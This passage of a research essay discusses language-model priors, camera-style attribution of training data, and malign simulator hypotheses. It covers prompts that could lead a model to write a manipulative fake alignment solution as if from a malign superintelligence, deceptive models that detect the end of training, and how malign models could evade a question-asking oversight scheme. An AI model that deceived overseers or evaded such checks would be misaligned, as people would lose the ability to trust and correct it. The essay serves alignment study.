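(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1/15) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%.

A model that had learned the statistics of these newspapers perfectly would complete "Last week the hospital admitted" with a number above 200 nine times out of ten. Training rewards this because average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The text also includes fiction, advertising, jokes and lies. A thousand novels about murderous robots raise the probability the model gives to such stories, even if none of the novelists expects a robot uprising.

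A language model can give a common answer even when the question determines a different one. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports tests of Llama 3, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers). When counting a row of identical letters, the model favoured common numbers such as multiples of ten. When decoding a simple cipher or forming an acronym, it favoured common words. These preferences tend to produce wrong answers on such tasks.

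*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a predictor of a camera feed. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data, in which people write, websites publish, and developers collect and filter the pages. To predict this feed well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. A prompt works like an observation, and the continuation is whatever would probably follow if that observation had come through the camera.

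Any finite collection of text leaves open much about the camera, the process that collects the text. For example, developers collect all the training text before some date, so one model might treat an article dated 2050 as real news from the future, while another treats it as something a person made up today. Both can predict the training text equally well, so which one training produces depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise one way rather than another.

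Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this choice in text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model often labelled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But its judgments were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

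### Who would have written this?

The same researchers gave text-davinci-002 the title "The future of AI", and it produced a bland article about jobs and the misuse of technology. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". It had supplied the name Sophia when those words came at the start.

This may mean that the article's style raised the probability of an AI author. But OpenAI had trained this version further with human feedback, which may have biased it towards mentioning AI. Articles by AI systems may also typically end with a line about authorship. The researchers got different outputs when they repeated the test later with the same settings.

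The inference is reasonable in itself. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human grandmasters in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, a prompt that calls for very good work becomes stronger evidence that an AI produced that work.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model could imitate a malign author if its prompt probably came from one. Suppose developers prompt a model with the title page of a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, dated next year. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to human researchers publishing such a solution by then. It assigns a one-in-10,000 chance to the existence of a malign superintelligence, which would have a one-in-ten chance of publishing a fake solution to manipulate its readers. The fake then has a probability of one in 100,000, ten times that of a real solution. If these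 are the only candidates, the model will write the fake about 91 per cent of the time.

In practice, an exaggerated claim or a parody by a human is far more likely than either hypothesis. Developers could rule out exaggeration and parody by adding favourable reviews, news reports and signed endorsements to the prompt. But a superintelligence could forge all of this evidence, so each addition may lower the probability of the human hypothesis more than that of the malign one.

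This can happen even if the model has no aims of its own and isn't superintelligent. A person who did their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write would also be a dangerous adviser. The mechanism doesn't need a simple universe full of simulators either, because the malign author lives in the world that the model is predicting. So far, this is only an argument. The GPT-3.5 sample shows that a model can name an AI as an author, but it doesn't show a model producing harmful advice because it attributed the advice to a malign AI.

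A better prior might not help. A thoughtful person who saw a complete solution appear overnight might also suspect that an AI wrote it, and a model with that person's prior would make the same inference. This is a problem because developers want to know whether the solution is correct, while the model predicts what the solution's probable author would write. A model that copies human forecasts on request avoids this problem because its training data contain people's answers to the question itself.

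### Keeping the predicted author human

Developers could try to make an AI author less likely by writing a prompt that describes, for example, a world where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, or a nuclear war after which surviving safety researchers continue their work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this only reduces the chance of someone building a malign AI later. If one already exists, it could forge the evidence of the disaster. In the example above, where the chance that such an AI already exists is one in 10,000, a prompt describing events with a probability of one in 100,000 would probably make the model treat the AI as the author again.

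Training only on older text lowers that starting probability, because fewer people could have built a dangerous AI by then. But it also removes recent data and limits what developers can ask the model. If developers keep the recent data but prompt the model with an invented past, the data contradict the prompt, and the model may treat the prompt as fiction or the result of manipulation.

Another option is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that its camera never records AI output. A few missed documents would contradict that rule. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, since a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

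Developers could also split a large project into many modest requests, each of which a human could plausibly fulfil. If each request independently has a probability p of a malign author, they can make about 1/p requests before they should expect one. They can't safely feed the results back in, because a year's research that appears overnight is more suspicious than research that took a year. This counts against amplification, which relies on such feedback. Training on its answers would also add AI-written text to the data. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about the combination, though they think some versions might work.

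Prompts could instead describe a world in which developers build AI by safer methods, but someone has to know which methods are safer. Restricting the output to computer-checkable proofs would exclude answers to almost everything people want to ask.

The researchers accept that careful prompting has a limit. They hope it can safely elicit work that a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Beyond that level, it is no longer plausible that humans wrote the work. They hope to use work within the limit to align the more powerful systems that come next.

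### Simulators behind the camera

A language model might also attribute its data to simulators. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could represent the source of its data. It could represent one physical process, in which particular people and computers collect text from the internet, or it could consider every process that might have produced the same data, as a predictor based on the universal prior does. Some of those processes are simulations that their makers could alter.

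Prompts do little here, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Unlikely events, such as a very lucky draw from a random number generator, may even make a simulation more probable. Using older text doesn't help either, since it doesn't lower the probability that the whole record is simulated.

A network may never represent simulators, because they don't help it predict the training text. But if training produces a general procedure that searches for explanations of the data, the search will include simulators as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues think developers would probably have to inspect the network's internal workings to be confident that it represents a physical camera. Human text does not settle this, because people who write about the world leave the same kind of record as people who write about simulations.

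### Changing what the text says about AI

Later evidence supports part of this picture. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. The kind of further training developers use to turn models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

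So the stories people tell about AI can affect how a model behaves when it has to act as an AI, even if those stories don't match anyone's considered forecast. Developers changed the outcome by changing how often a kind of document appeared in the training data, without giving the model any new evidence about whether real AI systems are safe. The experiment did not test whether an unusually difficult request leads a model to predict a malign author, and its results aren't evidence about simulators.

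### Measuring a prior with a chain of guesses

Psychologists can measure people's priors without asking for them. In iterated learning, each person sees some data and guesses what produced them, and the experimenter uses the guess to generate data for the next person. Over many rounds, the starting data lose their influence. If everyone shares a prior, updates it by Bayes' theorem and picks a guess at random according to the updated probabilities, the distribution of guesses eventually matches the prior.

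Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each. They repeated the procedure for film takings, film running times, poem lengths, cake baking times and the reigns of Pharaohs.

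GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people, although the researchers could only compare published graphs by eye. The exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4 gave more realistic figures. In such cases, a more accurate model is a less faithful copy of the prior people report, but may be closer to the one they would endorse after looking up the facts.

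For coins, GPT-4's guesses clustered near "always heads" and "always tails", as human guesses had. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that this pattern can appear even if the model has no prior favouring those extremes. Suppose a model always repeats the proportion it has just seen. After seven heads in ten tosses, it predicts 70 heads in 100, and the experimenter simulates ten new tosses with a 70 per cent chance of heads for the next round. The number of heads drifts from round to round until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. Because the expected number of heads doesn't change between rounds, a chain of rounds that starts with seven heads has a 70 per cent chance of ending at ten.

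A real prior would give the same final distribution from any reasonable starting value, so Cui and Yu varied the starting value. GPT-4o mini's results followed it almost exactly as the calculation predicts. Two Claude models gave guesses centred on a fair coin, whatever the starting value, and a Llama model favoured tails. On lifespans, every model they tested passed this test. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could still reflect a prior, but the pattern alone can't show that it does.

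Inferring a prior from ordinary behaviour relies on similar assumptions. Paninski's *Nonparametric inference of prior probabilities from Bayes-optimal behavior* treats each of a person's estimates as a constraint on the priors that could have led to it. In simulations of someone judging a coin over 150 tosses, the method recovered the prior well. It assumes that the person uses the data nearly optimally and that the experimenter knows which errors the person is trying to avoid. With few observations, even very implausible priors can fit.

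More recent comparisons find clear differences between models and people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 348 people estimated how likely it was that a man in a scenario was the pilot. Their average answer was about 77 per cent, compared with 87 for GPT-4o and 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with six or seven for GPT-4o and under four for Claude. A system that copied either model would give higher estimates than people do on average, and would lose most of the disagreement between them.

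*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) used iterated learning to estimate how trustworthy models expect others to be. The resulting prior predicted GPT-4.1's own choices better than a prior drawn from experiments with human players. This shows that the model's prior was not simply the human one, and that the method can reveal something about a model that human data would miss.

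### Putting a chosen prior into a network

If a network's own prior is the problem, developers might replace it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this for a small class of artificial languages, such as the one consisting of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The new prior favours languages that can be described with a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one.

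The researchers drew many languages from this prior. For each one, they trained a temporary copy of a network on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. After enough repetitions, the starting weights encoded an approximation of the prior.

On 56 languages it had not practised, the network needed about as many examples as a program that applied a similar prior directly. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The program took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network never took more than two and a half minutes.

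The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. The transferred prior reduced the loss by only about 0.006 bits per word. When they trained much smaller networks on 1/32 of the text, it reduced the loss by about 0.16 bits per word. So with enough familiar text, a network can score almost the same whichever prior it started with.

The experiment shows that a network can take on a prior that someone wrote down. McCoy and Griffiths wrote theirs by hand, drawing on earlier work, and did not measure it in people. Their method also needs examples sampled from the prior, and nobody can sample whole accounts of the world from the prior people would endorse on reflection.

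These experiments cover very small sets of hypotheses. A guess about a coin is one number, a guess about a causal relationship is two, and the artificial languages use at most ten symbols. None of these hypotheses is large enough to contain a reasoner, so none could be malign in Christiano's sense. The measurements are also too coarse to compare simulators with ordinary explanations. An answer with a probability of 3 per cent has about a one-in-20 chance of never appearing at the end of 100 chains, and detecting a 40-bit gap would take about a trillion trials, as it would with human choices between two texts. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's prior for how long men live, but they can't tell whether the model assigns simulators a prior 40 bits lower or 40 bits higher than an ordinary explanation.

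## Formal repairs that do without human judgement

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop malign hypotheses without using a human prior. Some change the formal prior by penalising slow programs, hiding the reference machine from simulators, or using hypotheses about a world that contains the reasoner. In another, the reasoner keeps the formal prior but asks a person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree. If one of these works with fewer drawbacks than a human prior, the malignity of the universal prior is a reason to adopt that repair rather than to prefer human priors.

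### Penalising slow programs

The camera argument depends on a short program that can run a universe for as long as its inhabitants need to evolve and take control of the output. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses the speed prior, which also penalises a program by the logarithm of its running time. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then costs

ℓ + log t bits,

so doubling the running time costs one bit.

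If Adversaria's program needs 2^400 steps to print the camera's data, its penalty is 400 bits. A program that predicts the data with approximations in 2^60 steps would get more weight even if its code were 300 bits longer. But the intended hypothesis, a full simulation of our own universe, might also need 2^400 steps, in which case the penalty would not favor it over Adversaria. Even if Adversaria took a thousand times as long, its penalty would be only ten bits larger. The penalty mainly moves weight from both universes to fast approximations, which the critic of time limits in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* distrusted.

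A malign program may not have to run a universe. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a program could reason abstractly about how likely it is that aliens control what we see. Such reasoning can be short and fast. A commenter asked how the program, without simulating the aliens, would know what they want it to print. Kosoy's metacosmology is one answer, but nobody has shown how accurate its estimates would be.

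The same post reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In these networks, each step of a computation has its own adjustable numbers, called weights. A short program can repeat one instruction a billion times, but such a network would need a billion separate sets of weights to do the same, so simulating a universe would take an enormous number of weights. The drawback is that the network has to relearn an operation everywhere it uses it. Networks that recognise images usually avoid this by using the same weights at every position in the picture.

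Penalties on running time also seem to favour honest models in ordinary training, because a deceptive model has to check whether training is over and an honest one doesn't. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger treats the fastest program as the smallest circuit that solves the task. He argues that the honest model's advantage can disappear when the fastest way to solve a task is to search for a solution and then run it.

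Suppose a circuit has to handle 1,000 classification tasks, each with its own training data. With invented figures, the options are as follows.

| Circuit | Gates for storage or search | Gates to run one solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores 1,000 ready-made solutions | 10,000,000 | Included | 10,000,000 |
| Searches for the fastest solution | 20,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,010,000 |
| Searches for any good solution | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,050,000 |

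The smallest circuit uses the quick search, which finds solutions five times larger than necessary. The extra 40,000 gates leave room for a model to check whether it is still in training. The penalty makes the whole circuit small, but nothing makes the circuit apply the same penalty to the models it finds.

One commenter asked why the fastest program wouldn't simply contain the right answers. Hubinger replied that a program that stores answers grows with every new task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, he would be surprised if a general method of stepping downhill were not the fastest way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter still suspected that people use machine learning because they don't know good rules in advance, not because it is fastest.

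Hubinger's result is also conditional on there being at least one task on which a fast search finds a deceptive model. He concluded that a time penalty can't be the entire solution but might be part of one. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more optimistic. It questions Hubinger's proof and argues that a time penalty, combined with the preference for simplicity already present in network training, generally works against deception.

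### Hiding the reference machine

Xu guesses that simulators gain 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on users whose reference machine suits the simulators. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, he suggests using very precise historical data to determine the machine, such as every temperature reading from thousands of weather stations over a year. Simulators who cannot reproduce the readings cannot tell which machine we use, so they cannot single us out by it. They would keep only the ten bits that Xu estimates they gain by concentrating on important decisions.

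The number of possible machines limits how much this can help. If the data are used to select from a list of 1,000 machines, and at least one of them favours the simulators, the simulators lose at most about ten bits by not knowing which machine was selected. Removing 20 to 30 bits would take a list of a million to a billion machines. The users also have to draw a single machine. If they averaged the priors of all the machines, the result would be the universal prior of some other machine, as Young proved, and simulators could target that one.

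A randomly drawn machine can predict worse than the best machine on the list, but only by a limited amount. If every machine on the list can emulate every other with a prefix of at most 1,000 bits, the drawn machine's total loss is at most 1,000 bits greater than the best machine's.

Xu names two assumptions that could fail. One is that no universe has enough computing power to reproduce our history exactly. The other is that simulators in different universes don't coordinate. If they did, they could agree to push each decision in the same direction, and it wouldn't matter which of them our machine favoured.

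### Putting the reasoner in the world

Both repairs leave the intended hypothesis with a long pointer to the camera. One could instead build a "naturalised" predictor, which takes into account that it exists in a physical world and that somebody is using it. *Some problems with making induction benign* tests this idea on the task of predicting what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought.

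The naturalised predictor makes the anthropic update itself, so simulators lose that advantage. But they can respond by building their own predictors, giving them the same data ours has seen, and following it with a manipulative message. If they guess our data well, most predictors that have seen it will be theirs, so ours would expect the message to come next.

Ruling out simulated predictors would not be enough, because the simulators could use real planets. They would have many galaxies, and could fill some with "zoos" that resemble naturally inhabited planets and use nanobots to control what the person in the room writes.

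The predictor could give more weight to places with more influence over the universe, since a natural Earth probably has more influence than any one zoo. But its designers would have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything about them. If the designers overvalued some region of space, aliens could give their zoos access to that region. The post's author and Christiano were pessimistic about getting this right.

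Kosoy commented that a reasoner with the correct goals would make this adjustment without a special rule, because it would care most about the cases where its actions have the largest effects. The problem then becomes learning the goals. She also suggested letting a reasoner's hypotheses refer to its own source code without adding much to their length. The intended hypothesis could then specify the reasoner's location as "the place where this code runs", which is much shorter than a description of one camera on one planet.

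Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) develops a more thorough version. In addition to the laws of physics, a Cartesian hypothesis needs "bridge rules" that specify where the sensor is and how its physical state becomes data. These rules include entry C in the camera ledger, and Kosoy and Appel think they probably take more bits than the laws. Simulators can arrange their universe so that the bridge rules are simpler, which gives the simulation hypothesis a large advantage.

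A physicalist hypothesis describes the physical states of the world and the results of computations, without singling out an observer. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the world runs. The reasoner knows its own source code, so it can find itself by checking where the world runs that code and on what inputs. In the ledger's invented example, the intended hypothesis no longer needs 150 bits to specify the camera.

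The change also affects what a reasoner expects when its observations are unusual. "All the pixels go black" is a short description of a camera's input, so a Cartesian reasoner gives noticeable weight to the hypothesis that the laws of nature will change when that happens. In physical terms, a towel over the lens is just another complicated arrangement of matter, and Kosoy and Appel say that covering a camera with one should not be expected to change the laws of physics.

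"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the hypotheses represent uncertainty. A reasoner inside a world cannot hold a complete description of it, because the world is larger than the reasoner, so its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent. The reasoner judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy says this kind of uncertainty is essential. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

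Physicalism restricts the preferences the reasoner can have. Under its "monotonicity principle", the reasoner can never count running more computations as making the universe worse. The destruction of the universe is then the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. Most people can imagine a world that would be worse than having no world at all. In a later review of the work, Kosoy said that every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical claim. She had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on the open ones. She and Appel had not proved that their reasoner learns any faster than a Cartesian one.

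### Whether removing the bridge rules is enough

In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy said that physicalism leaves some malign hypotheses in the prior but removes their astronomical advantage. Christiano agreed that the bridge rules were one advantage, but thought that simulators would still gain by concentrating on influential decisions. He thought that ruling them out, if possible at all, would require an approach based on decisions.

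He had in mind a reasoner that has goals for the world and uses induction only to find out how its choices affect them. Kosoy replied that physicalism already works roughly this way, since it evaluates whole policies and has no separate expectations about experience. She asked what was left for a malign hypothesis to explain. Without bridge rules, hypotheses compete to explain the laws of physics, and simulators don't obviously explain those laws better than the laws themselves do.

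Christiano wasn't sure he understood how her reasoner differed from others that judge policies by their consequences. The exchange also did not resolve the case of a system that must learn its goals by predicting what a human would want, since simulators can attack that prediction with or without bridge rules.

Kosoy proposed another repair in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Her proposal draws the laws of physics from a prior that favours short programs, then draws a random machine, usually large but easy to run, as the bridge rule that turns their output into observations. Since the proposal already allows for complicated bridge rules, she expected simulators to gain little from having simpler ones.

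Christiano had considered something similar. He worried about a "giant" universe that runs every possible computation and leaves the machine to pick out the right one, which would put all the complexity in the machine, where it would not be penalized. Kosoy answered that it would be penalized heavily, because a random machine is very unlikely to contain a particular mechanism. Her answer seems to count against the intended hypothesis too, if reading our camera also takes a particular mechanism.

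Christiano worried more broadly that designers would have to find every flaw in a formal prior before an attacker did. Bridge rules were only one flaw he knew of. He still preferred a competitive system, which would infer for itself, for example, that some decisions matter more than others.

Kosoy thought many flaws in a prior would be harmless. If a prior wrongly favours a certain kind of universe, the simulators it favours will have evolved in such universes and will probably share the bias. They will then waste effort on the wrong targets, which makes them weaker competitors to the intended hypothesis. This argument is plausible for a bias about physics, but less so for a mistake that simulators can discover by reasoning.

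### Asking when the models disagree

An attack succeeds only if somebody acts on the false prediction. Cohen's system, which asks the person it copies when its models disagree, could prevent this without repairing the prior. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the system ranks the models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models.

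The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models it kept assigns to it. Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 90 per cent and action B 10 per cent, while the only other model gives them 60 and 40. The system does A with a probability of 60 per cent and B with 10 per cent. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, it asks the person to choose. If the correct model is among those kept, a malign model can make the system ask more often, but it can't raise the probability of an action above what the correct model assigns.

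Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The system had about half a million models of the agent, and α was 10^(−14). Over 20 runs, each with roughly 12,300 recommendations, the system asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

They prove that questions become rarer, that unlikely events stay unlikely, and that the chance of the correct model ever leaving the set is at most α/w, where w is its prior probability. The guarantee on unlikely events does not cover cases in which the correct model has left.

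For the travel agent, α/w is about one in 190 million if all the models start with equal weight. The other limits are far too loose to be useful. The limit on questions, which bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, is about 2 × 10^50 for this example, although a run has only 32,768 steps. The limit on bad events falls below 100 per cent only for events whose probability under the agent, written as a decimal, starts with more than 10^19 zeros. The system did much better than the proofs guarantee. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

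Besides a correct model among the hypotheses, the results require the designers to set α well below that model's prior probability, which they can only estimate. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the system chose it. Kosoy noted in the discussion of the method that the two choices are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference.

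Someone also has to be available to answer, and waiting has to be safe. Christiano asked what would happen if many systems stopped to ask at the same time. Kosoy hoped to avoid this by starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise the rest.

### Thirty bits

The method fails if the correct model is too improbable to enter the set. Suppose a malign model starts 30 bits ahead and both models predict correctly. The malign one has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, times as much weight. The correct model's share is

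1/(1 + 2^30) ≈ 0.93 parts in a billion.

If α is one in a million, the system drops the correct model. It then detects no disagreement when the malign model makes its false prediction, so it doesn't send a query. The system would keep the correct model only if α were below about one in 1.07 billion.

The designers could choose such a value, and the α in the travel example would tolerate a lead of 46 bits. But the set can hold up to 1/α models, and tolerating each extra bit means halving α, which doubles that maximum. For a lead of 100 bits, the maximum is about 10^30 models.

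Watching the person for longer first will not help. A malign model that waits to attack makes the same correct predictions as the correct model, so its lead stays at 30 bits. Cohen and colleagues point out that early training can raise the correct model's weight very quickly when many of the other models predict something different.

Christiano's warning about confidence thresholds rests on this arithmetic. Kosoy had suggested that physicalism would make the thresholds workable, but Christiano didn't think that removing the bridge rules would narrow the gap enough.

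Even when the correct model is in the set, malign models could use up the person's time by failing at different moments, as in Christiano's worst case. Cohen thought they had no reason to cooperate in this way, because a model that fails while the correct one is still in the set only triggers a question and loses its own chance, which benefits the others. He expected many malign models to fail at the same important moments, so one answer would expose them all.

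Christiano replied with a counting argument. Suppose there are two billion competent malign models and the system can ask only a billion questions. Then at some of the two billion best moments for an attack, the system has at most a 50 per cent chance of asking. Cohen answered that the system doesn't choose in advance when to ask, because disagreement between models triggers the question. Hubinger thought that malign models might coordinate anyway, and another commenter noted that some might share enough goals to sacrifice themselves for each other.

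### Comparison with a human prior

| Approach | Part of the attack it blocks | What users must trust | Predictive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time penalty | Running a universe until simulators evolve | That fast programs will not find slower malign ones | Gives little weight to true theories that are slow to simulate |
| Machine chosen by history | Targeting users with a favourable machine | That simulators cannot reproduce the history or coordinate | A fixed number of bits at most |
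| Physicalism | Exploiting the cost of locating the sensor | An unfinished theory and its restriction on goals | Unknown |
| Asking on disagreement | Acting on a false prediction | That the correct model is in the set and a person can answer | Delays, and no answer of its own while it waits |
| Human prior | Giving high initial weight to stories that people find implausible | People's judgement and the model that copies it | Patterns that people cannot understand or use |

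Changing the reference machine adds a fixed number of bits to the total prediction loss, however much data comes in. People who can't use everything in the data may predict slightly worse on every record, as in the hospital example, so their total loss can keep growing. With enough data, a formal prior is likely to predict better than they do.

With a human prior, nobody has to list the simulators' tricks beforehand. If people find a story about simulators implausible, it loses weight whether its advantage came from a short pointer, a favourable machine or a concentration on important decisions. But this works only for hypotheses that people can read. A formal rule can use running time and source code even if the hypothesis is a billion network weights that nobody understands.

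A human prior could also supply what the questioning method lacks. If people rate the simulator story 40 bits less probable than the ordinary explanation, the ordinary one stays in the set even with α at one in a million, unless the simulator story predicts the data about 60 bits better.
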